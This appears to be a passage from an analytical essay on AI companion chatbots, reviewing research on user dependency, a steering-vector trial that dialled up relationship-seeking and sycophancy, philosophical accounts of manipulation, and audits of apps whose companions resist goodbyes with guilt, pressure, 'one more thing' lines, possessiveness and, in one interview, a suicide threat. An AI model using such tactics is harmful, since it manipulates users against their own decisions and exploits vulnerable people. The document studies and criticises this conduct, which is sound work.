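The philosopher Dennis Weiss discussed similar attachments in "Seduced by the Machine", a 2014 essay mainly about robots. Brown's blog post *PhD in Counseling or Masters in Manipulation?* describes the essay as mediating between two positions. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, regards attachments to sociable robots as inauthentic. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that authenticity matters little and that people's relations with machines are simply changing. Weiss also observes that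 people resist attempts to demystify these relations. If he is right, explaining to Dana how her companion works may not make it much less appealing.

Brown thinks "seduction" is too mild a word for chatbots and prefers "manipulation", because companies have designed them to exploit people's emotions. A companion could be both seductive and manipulative. "Seductive" describes its pull on the user, while "manipulative" usually also implies that someone is at fault, which needs a separate argument.

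### How seductiveness could lead to harm

One view is that the more seductive a companion is, the more harm it does. Another is that seductiveness is harmless unless it leads to something bad. To compare these views, suppose that every hour with her companion is worth 5 to Dana, and that each additional hour displaces something better than the last (the numbers are again invented).

| Hour of use | What it replaces | Value of what it replaces | Gain or loss | Total so far |
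|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Scrolling | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | Television | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Third | Sleep | 8 | −3 | −2 |

A mildly seductive companion that keeps Dana talking for an hour does her good, while a more seductive one that keeps her up talking for three hours harms her, even though the conversation is just as good. The second view is right that the harm comes from the lost sleep. But here she lost sleep because the companion was so seductive, so its maker cannot excuse the design by pointing out that conversation is harmless. If Dana would otherwise have spent the extra two hours scrolling, the more seductive companion would have done her more good than the milder one.

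Seductiveness can also harm a user without making her use the companion more. If Dana spends her working day missing the companion, she is worse off even if she never stays up late talking to it.

People normally stop doing something when they have had enough of it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can stay just as strong while liking declines, and the person then loses an ordinary signal to stop.

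An absorbing novel can keep a reader up until three in the morning, but it ends, she usually enjoys it for as long as she wants to go on, and the publisher earns nothing extra from her lost sleep. A gambling machine has no set end and pays out unpredictably. Its owner generally earns more the longer people play, and some gamblers go on long after they have stopped enjoying it.

A companion, like the machine, has no end, and some companion apps also charge users in ways that reward long sessions. Time with a companion may be well spent, as it may be with the novel. Unlike either, a companion can respond to what a particular user tells it. The better comparison depends largely on whether users keep wanting a companion even when they like it less.

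### A trial of relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

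To control the dose, they used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, that would make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one layer and less likely when subtracted. They found it by training on nearly 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one. If h is the model's own list at that layer, the steered model uses

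h + λv,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it is the warmest version in the trial, and at λ = −1 the coldest. The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that was much smaller than the leading ones, and checked with 297 people that users perceived the dose as intended.

Written instructions such as "be friendly" are an alternative to steering, but users can talk a model out of them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

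The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about British policy. They also randomly gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one session with the chatbot and answered questions again roughly a month later.

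#### Liking fell and attachment grew

Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), but not more helpful. Appeal, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5. The most relationship-seeking version was less appealing, perhaps because people find extravagant displays of feeling from a machine off-putting.

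Scores for 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 suggest that makers have not yet passed the level of warmth that attracts users most. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and a somewhat warmer model would have been more seductive.

Relationship-seeking versions were rated 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Companies that train models on users' first reactions will therefore overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

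Attachment, by contrast, increased. The main measure was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed at the end of each week that they felt sad their conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster at higher doses. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. In a good friendship, excitement may fade while attachment grows, but one would expect the feeling of being understood to grow too.

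Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. "Finished this week" then meant finished for good, so the rise may partly reflect ordinary sadness at an ending. Sadness that something is over, such as a good holiday, is also an imperfect measure of wanting more of it.

Two other results suggest that the wanting was real. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no such effect. The researchers also told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye on their own time. In the month-long trial, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as among people who had only one session. But people also often said goodbye to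 the coldest version, and on average the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

Some of what drew people to the relationship-seeking versions may have been flattery rather than warmth. On a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used.

#### No measurable gain or loss in health

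Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either score. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This interval includes only very small average effects in either direction. For social health, the estimated effect was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

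The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their feelings were no different, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Emotional conversations therefore do not seem to have done harm, but may have lacked some benefit of the political ones. The comparison with the single-session group is weaker than those within the trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

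These results count against the idea that a more seductive companion quickly damages the average user. But the trial left out the main way seductiveness could have harmed Dana. It measured how much participants wanted a companion but gave them a fixed 5 to 10 minutes a day with the chatbot, so those who wanted more could not stay up until two in the morning talking to it.

The randomised comparison was also between warmer and colder chatbots, not between using a chatbot and not using one. The participants were ordinary adults, only 4% of whom had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support, so serious harm to a few vulnerable people might not show up in the average result.

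### How many people showed signs of dependency

An average can also hide people whose liking and wanting diverge. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant, one in liking, based on how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and one in wanting, based on separation distress. Together, the two trends gave four profiles.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
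|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The researchers regard falling liking with rising wanting as a sign that dependency is forming. To show how much relationship-seeking added to this risk, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

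number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

The number was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, which means about 4 extra cases per 100 users. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that the rate rose from roughly 21 to 25 per 100. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones.

Real companionship usually combines emotional conversation with relationship-seeking behavior by the AI, so the researchers also compared people who experienced both with people who had political conversations with a relationship-avoiding version. The number needed to harm was 11, and the odds ratio of 1.70 implies a rise from roughly 18 cases per 100 people to 27.

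The increase matters less than it would if every case were one of dependency, because the profile depends only on the direction of the two trends. Someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and felt slightly sadder each Friday could qualify. The profile also includes nearly a fifth of the people who spent the month debating British policy with a chatbot designed to be emotionally distant. Few of them can have been dependent in the ordinary sense of finding it hard to give up. The trial is better evidence that relationship-seeking makes liking and wanting diverge than it is of how many users become dependent.

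### Whether heavy users are addicted

Some researchers go further and describe heavy use as an addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating it as a possible behavioural addiction, an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to pseudosocial companions and to "epistemic rabbit holes". The last type suggests that a chatbot can absorb people without offering them a relationship.

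A widely used framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood (mood modification), must increase to have the same effect (tolerance) and causes distress when it stops (withdrawal). It also conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after trying to quit (relapse).

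In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions and sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. One user's account clearly describes wanting without much liking. The user was "really anxious every time I'm not online", but felt bad while chatting because the AI boyfriend was fake.

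The signs varied by the companion's role. Romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to users' offline lives was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If these figures are representative, romantic companions are not the most disruptive, perhaps because people act on a coach's advice.

The posts may well not be representative, because people who post about their companions probably have unusually strong feelings about them, and the researchers took only the more popular posts from the Character.AI community. They also inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote, without diagnosing anyone. Some of these signs are weak evidence anyway. For example, people also modify their mood when they play music to cheer themselves up. The researchers also relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", which makes it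 easier to mistake fondness for addiction.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that researchers had adapted many measures of AI dependence from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Some of these measures may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. An accountant who would struggle to work without a chatbot could score highly without being emotionally attached to it. Other scales measure strong attachment but not signs of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), another review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although some researchers apply criteria from the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5.

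The same behaviour can also support either interpretation. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal, but acknowledges that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also grieve when a friend moves away, and few would call them addicted. Distress shows that someone valued what they lost or had come to rely on it, but not that it was bad for them.

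Kirk and colleagues do not call their result addiction. Larger doses of an addictive drug usually increase dependence, whereas the highest dose of relationship-seeking put people off. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, and they found no average harm from relationship-seeking. They think displacement, in which heavy use replaces healthier activities, may be a better description.

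Another approach separates healthy from unhealthy attachment. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, Julian De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. He does not regard attachment as harmful in itself, but thinks it can become dysfunctional when a companion responds inconsistently. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, proposes looking at how well people adapt when the relationship changes or ends. If Dana's companion disappeared, a fortnight of misery would be understandable. If she still could not work or see friends a year later, she would have a problem, whether or not psychiatrists called it an addiction. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean following users for months after they lost a companion, since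 a questionnaire on the day of the loss could not distinguish the two outcomes.

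## Manipulation

Calling a companion manipulative, and not just seductive, implies that its influence wrongs the user. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not at first inclined to do. Rational persuasion and coercion do that too, but persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one sensible option, as a robber with a gun does. Manipulation does neither, but the same is true of plenty of harmless influence. A man who wears a smart suit to a job interview isn't giving the interviewers an argument or threatening them, and few people would call him manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes wearing the suit from manipulation such as a guilt trip.

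### Five accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily discover it. Targeted advertising fits this definition well. The paper cites internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure, although Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A girl who saw an advertisement for diet pills at such a moment would not know why she was seeing it then.

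But people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip someone have usually tried to manipulate them and failed, because people can take account of an influence they can see. That seems wrong when a man knows his mother is making him feel guilty and drives over to see her anyway. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the moral worry that if manipulation is hidden by definition, the obvious remedy is to teach victims to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

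Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine and a message flashed on a cinema screen could make someone buy a drink without considering it. But hardly anything would count as manipulation if it had to bypass reason entirely, since even the guilty son thinks about whether to go. Requiring only that it skip conscious deliberation would include too much, because people believe most of what others tell them without deliberating. A stranger who gives a traveller directions, for example, has not manipulated him. Another option is to say that manipulation subverts reason by distorting deliberation. This covers the guilty son but leaves open what counts as distortion.

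According to Robert Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator tries to make another person violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, for example by believing something false or feeling more guilt than the facts warrant. A fraudster who texts a mother, pretending to be her child in trouble, tries to cause both a false belief and an unwarranted emotion. The account also explains why the same words can be innocent or manipulative. "You promised" is a fair reminder if the speaker thinks the promise still binds, but a guilt trip if the speaker knows it doesn't. Noggle later broadened the account from tricks to mistakes, mainly to cover manipulation by pressure.

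Klenk objects that people can manipulate others without intending them to make a mistake. For example, many website owners run automated tests that show different designs to different visitors, then adopt whichever sells more. The winning design may rely on a trick the owner never thought of. Klenk therefore proposes that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective, by a method that isn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. On this view, a manipulator uses whatever works, much as a bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

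This indifference account covers the website owner and a recommender system that picks videos only because they hold attention, but it seems to cover too much. A friend who hugs Tom after the quarrel with his sister may do it because hugs calm people down rather than to reveal any reason to him, but she isn't manipulating him. Klenk acknowledges a related risk, that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good designs from bad ones.

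Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, looks at results instead of methods. An AI's statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to lead the person to an option that she would consider worse, under semi-ideal conditions, than the one she would otherwise have chosen. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has

1. been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the choice, and
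2. had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

They are only "semi-ideal" because she may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. The final judgement is hers. A test based instead on what is really good for her would allow, and might even require, an AI to deceive her for her own benefit.

Tarsney's test handles misleading truths well. A car maker can advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one, and a buyer who knew both facts might choose differently. But suppose a friend gets Tom to ring his sister by pretending that she is ill, and Tom would agree on reflection that ringing her was the better choice. The friend has manipulated him, yet the test doesn't count the lie as manipulation, although Tarsney's parallel test counts it as deception. The test can also count honest advice as manipulation if it accidentally leads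 someone astray. These problems are smaller for Tarsney than they would be for the others, because the test is meant as a standard for AI, where effects matter more than motives, and not as an analysis of the ordinary word.

### The accounts applied to three cases

Suppose Dana says goodnight to her AI companion, and it replies, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." It also praises every poem she writes, and she knows it would praise anything. When she mentions that her feet hurt, it recommends a brand of running shoes. Whether each of these is manipulation depends on the account of manipulation one uses and on a few further facts.

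| Account | "One more thing" | Praise she knows to be automatic | Recommending shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if someone means it to keep her and she couldn't easily tell | No, unless it is meant to sway her without her noticing | Yes, if the maker hides a commission |
| Bypassing reason | Partly, if she answers before deciding whether to stay | Yes, if it raises her confidence although she gives it no weight | No if it gives reasons, yes if it exploits her affection |
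| Trickery | Yes, if someone means her to expect news that doesn't exist | Yes, if someone means her to feel prouder than the poems deserve | Yes, if someone means her to think the advice is impartial |
| Indifference | Yes, if the line is there because it keeps people talking | Yes, since praise for everything cannot show her which poems are good | Yes, if the commission explains the recommendation |
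| Semi-ideal conditions | Yes, if on reflection she would rather have gone to bed | No, until it leads to a choice she would reject, such as paying to publish | No, if she would still want the shoes when fully informed |

Klenk's and Tarsney's accounts of manipulation disagree most clearly about good recommendations made for a hidden reason. Suppose a companion recommends excellent shoes that suit Dana perfectly, but only because its maker earns a secret commission. This is manipulation on Klenk's account but not on Tarsney's. Each seems partly right, because Dana could reasonably complain about the companion but not about the shoes. If the maker disclosed the commission, the influence would no longer be hidden, but the commission would still be the reason for the recommendation.

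Dana knows where the praise comes from, but she may not know what it does to her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, knowing that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect. So even if users know what they are dealing with, as defenders claim, they may not see how it influences them. But if Dana had chosen to turn the praise on, as a cheerful start to the day, it is hard to see who would have wronged her. The indifference account therefore needs some exception for influence that people knowingly choose for themselves.

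### Whether software can manipulate without intentions

In the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, manipulation requires an intention, and philosophers dispute whether language models have any. One solution is to treat the system's builders as the manipulators. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives an imaginary case in which this fails. An engineer at Instagram trains an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing propaganda for an insurrection, because some viewers like it and others are too appalled to look away. The algorithm seems to manipulate at least the appalled viewers, but the engineer never intended to manipulate anyone.

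Simply dropping the requirement of intention would make the definition of manipulation too broad. In another of the article's examples, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with. He feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

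The article's solution is to add a condition. A feature manipulates people if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. The algorithm meets the added condition because it shows propaganda on account of how well propaganda keeps people watching. The stranger's face doesn't meet it, since the face's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does.

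On this view, whether a companion manipulates Dana by begging her not to leave depends on how it came to beg. If the model learned to beg from romantic fiction, and nobody selected replies for their effect on users, the companion is more like Daniel's stranger. If its maker trained it to lengthen conversations, and begging survived because it had that effect, the companion manipulates her even if no employee knows. If an employee instructed it to beg to keep users online, this is ordinary human manipulation carried out through software.

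The reason a companion begs users to stay can also change. Suppose the habit began by accident, but the company discovers that begging keeps users online and leaves it in place for that reason. That effect then helps explain why the companion still begs, and the company can no longer say it merely inherited the habit.

Treating the software as the manipulator does not excuse its maker. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite he didn't intend. Cardiff University's article similarly concludes that companies must take appropriate precautions before they release potential manipulators.

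### What companions reply to a goodbye

The best evidence about how often companion apps use such tactics comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate could exceed half in very long conversations. A goodbye is useful to a company that wants to keep people online, because it shows when they are about to leave.

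The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played a human user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, for example with "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of them sorted the replies, agreeing almost every time, and found six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
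|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Speaks as if the user needs permission to go, or acts out holding on to them | 13% |
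| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies, or 31%, were manipulative.

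Both averages depend on a broad definition of manipulation. About a third of the replies counted were of the type "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive character who won't let anyone leave may be doing what the user who created it asked. The figures are therefore better evidence of what users are likely to encounter than of what companies intended. The researchers leave open whether the tactics came from optimisation, developers' instructions or the models' training.

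Flourish is still an important comparison because it shows that a companion can accept a goodbye. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one, and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. The researchers predicted its result and attribute it to the app's focus on well-being. But one app isn't enough to tell whether the purpose, the business model or the wording of its instructions made the difference. Among the other five, business models don't consistently match behaviour. Chai carried advertising but had the lowest rate, less than half that of Replika, which carried none.

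### What the replies do to users

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to choose and send a farewell message. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes, not knowing that they would be paid a small amount for any extra time.

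| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Seconds beyond neutral | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 15.9 | – | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 81.9 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 47.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 39.2 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 27.2 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
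| Neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 41.7 | 25.8 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×". This refers to the number of messages after "one more thing", which rose from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because the baseline was close to zero. Four of the five lines kept people less than 50 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye, and "one more thing" kept them less than 90 seconds longer.

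The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative line, 50 for each tactic. About 75% of these participants restated their wish to leave, 43% replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, with some fitting more than one category. One told Jessie, "You can't stop me." Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of participants repeating that they wanted to leave.

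The exception was "one more thing", after which every participant in the sample showed curiosity, often by asking what the thing was. Statistical analysis also suggested that curiosity was the main reason people stayed after that line. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they started talking to only 15 minutes earlier.

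A further experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the line "one more thing" with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The length of the chat made no difference. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment from continuing stayed at about 57. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking in the steering-vector trial, in a much milder form.

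However, curiosity is not a failure of reason. It is sensible to wait if a friend at the door has one more thing to say. If arousing curiosity is wrong here, it is because there is nothing to be curious about, or because the only aim is to delay someone. The experiment shows that the line works, but not that it manipulates people under every account of manipulation.

Tarsney suggests measuring an AI's influence by comparing what people would choose without it, what they choose after it, and what they endorse with the relevant information and time to think. The farewell experiment measured only the first two. The repeated goodbyes suggest that many participants would not have endorsed a long delay, but nobody asked them the next day whether they minded. They had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying on did not go against their own decision, as it would for Dana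 if she had resolved to be in bed by eleven.

A 40-second delay in saying goodbye is trivial on one evening, and repeated every night it would take about four hours of a user's time in a year. This assumes the tactic keeps working, but most people would probably learn to ignore it. The more serious possibility is that a companion's reply restarts a conversation that then runs for an hour. The experiment had a ten-minute limit, so it couldn't capture such conversations and is weak evidence about the users most at risk.

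### What the tactics cost the company

Companies might drop these tactics if users disliked them enough. In the last experiment, 1,137 Americans imagined using an invented app, read its reply to a goodbye and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply. It averaged 74 when the companion described grabbing the user by the arm, 70 when it said that it existed solely for the user and 60 when it demanded an answer. These three replies also made people more inclined to criticise the app to others. The first two made them feel more strongly that the company should be liable and deserved to be sued.

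Some participants in the earlier experiment had already complained on Reddit without being asked. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners.

But "one more thing", which had kept people longest, did not increase any of these risks. "You're leaving already?" increased only the sense that the company should be liable, and only slightly. People rated both messages as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but did not mind enough to want to leave. They were reacting to an imaginary app, and real customers might behave differently. If their reactions are a fair guide, complaints and cancellations will push companies away from the crudest tactics and towards the one that works best.

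This result also bears on the hidden-influence account. If people who read "one more thing" can tell that it is somewhat manipulative, its influence is not well hidden, at least when a researcher has asked them to look. Either the line isn't manipulation, or manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The second seems more plausible, because many familiar guilt trips are just as obvious.

### Companions that resist a break-up

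*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, from September 2026, comes closer to showing what happens when someone tries to leave a companion after months together, which a chat with a stranger called Jessie cannot show. Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their conversations.

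One woman had a relationship with a user-made character on Character.AI, based on a figure in a book she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first but grew possessive, and told her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, he begged her not to leave and threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real but was still frightened, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

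Other companions used less dramatic ways to keep users from leaving. A student who planned to delete Replika after her exams said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He set aside his own troubles to ask what was worrying it. Another woman's companion would block her after an argument, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

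Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves. A quarrel can therefore be as profitable as flattery, because people who care about a relationship will work to repair it.

The interviews show what can happen but not how often, because only sixteen people took part, some had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Users' accounts also can't establish why a companion behaved as it did. The paper describes companions as "designed to hold onto their users", but the character who threatened suicide was created by a user who based him on a mentally ill man in a novel. On the account that manipulation doesn't require intentions, whether the threat was manipulative depends on whether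 this behavior stayed in the product partly because it kept people using it. Either way, letting a character threaten suicide to a young woman who was trying to leave was a serious failure of care by the platform.

Some companions also encouraged their users to leave the house. When the Replika user said she wanted to talk to people instead, Replika agreed that this might be good for her, then added that she would always have it. The reply supports her and also reminds her to come back, and a considerate friend might say something similar.

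### Whether human partners do the same

Defenders can object that people treat each other this way all the time. Hosts protest when guests get up to go, lovers beg each other to stay, and friends praise bad poems. If these people aren't manipulators, it seems unfair to call a companion manipulative for copying them.

Some people who pressure others to stay are manipulators. A man who threatens suicide only to keep his girlfriend manipulates her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips and threats to sulk among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulation. The objection therefore applies only to the milder replies. But these include "You're leaving already?", an example of the most common tactic in the apps, and "one more thing", the most effective line in the experiment.

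Critics can reply that companions operate on a different scale from people. Tarsney argues that society can tolerate mild deception between people because they expect it of each other and are roughly equal in skill. AI systems can address millions of people at once and may become far more persuasive than their listeners, so Tarsney would hold them to stricter standards than people.

Scale alone does not make a harmless remark wrong, though. A company that prints a million cards saying "Miss you already" isn't manipulating anyone. But scale does let a company learn more. With a million goodbyes a night, it could try twenty replies and keep whichever delayed people longest, whereas a host has only a few guests to learn from.

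The more important difference is therefore how the reply came about. A host who says "Already?" is usually expressing disappointment, and stops when her guest mentions an early train. A company that selects the reply because it delays people has no such reason to stop. The closest human equivalent is a salesman following a script that his employer has tested on thousands of customers, and people do suspect such salesmen of manipulation. The comparison with human behaviour therefore supports the critics if a company selected its replies for their effect, but nobody outside the companies has yet provided evidence of this for the apps in the audit.

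A companion's plea can also mislead a user about what is at stake. When Tom's wife asks him not to go out, she stands to lose an evening with him, so her plea gives him a real reason to stay. On the usual view of today's systems, nothing bad happens to a companion when Dana closes the app, even though its telling her that it needs her appears to give her the same kind of reason. The company loses when she leaves. If someone designed the plea to make her feel guilty, it is trickery in Noggle's sense, because the guilt doesn't fit the facts. Whether pretending to care wrongs her in itself is a separate question about friendship.

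Dana can close the app without hurting anyone, so a defender could argue that the companion is less dangerous than a human partner, but people don't always use that freedom. The participants all knew that Jessie was an AI. Among those who replied when Jessie claimed to exist solely for them, 54% did so politely, and one kept reassuring the chatbot after making clear that it was time to go. Another participant, whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

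Holding companions to a stricter standard would also do less harm than holding people to it. A rule against pleading would stop Tom's wife from telling him something true and important. The same rule for companions would deprive users of little, and those who want a clinging character in a story could still ask for one. Flourish replied to all 200 goodbyes without trying to keep the user from leaving.

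## Autonomy and dependence

Users' dependence on companions is little evidence by itself that companions weaken autonomy, though critics often cite it. Dependence here means reliance that users find hard to reduce or would be distressed to lose. People also depend on spouses, old friends and insulin, and most of them govern their lives just as well. Telling when dependence on a companion does weaken autonomy requires an account of autonomy, and in particular of what makes a desire a person's own.

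### Three accounts of autonomy

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. A smoker may want a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, and also want not to act on that desire, which is a second-order one. Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates his addiction with one who is content with it. Both take the drug, but only the contented one acts on a desire he has made his own. Gerald Dworkin used a similar idea to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. Knox and colleagues use the same distinction to criticise companies for serving only first-order desires, which they compare to handing a cigarette to a person trying to quit.

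However, a person can be manipulated into endorsing a desire. If a cult trains a man to want to serve its leader and to be glad that he wants it, his desires are perfectly consistent. Historical accounts therefore make a person's ownership of a desire depend on how it arose. On John Christman's version, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, provided that nothing stops her from reflecting clearly. A taste for opera learned from an aunt would normally pass this test, while the cult member's devotion would probably fail. But everyone's desires come partly from an upbringing they did not choose, so the account needs a way to distinguish histories that corrupt a desire from those that merely explain it.

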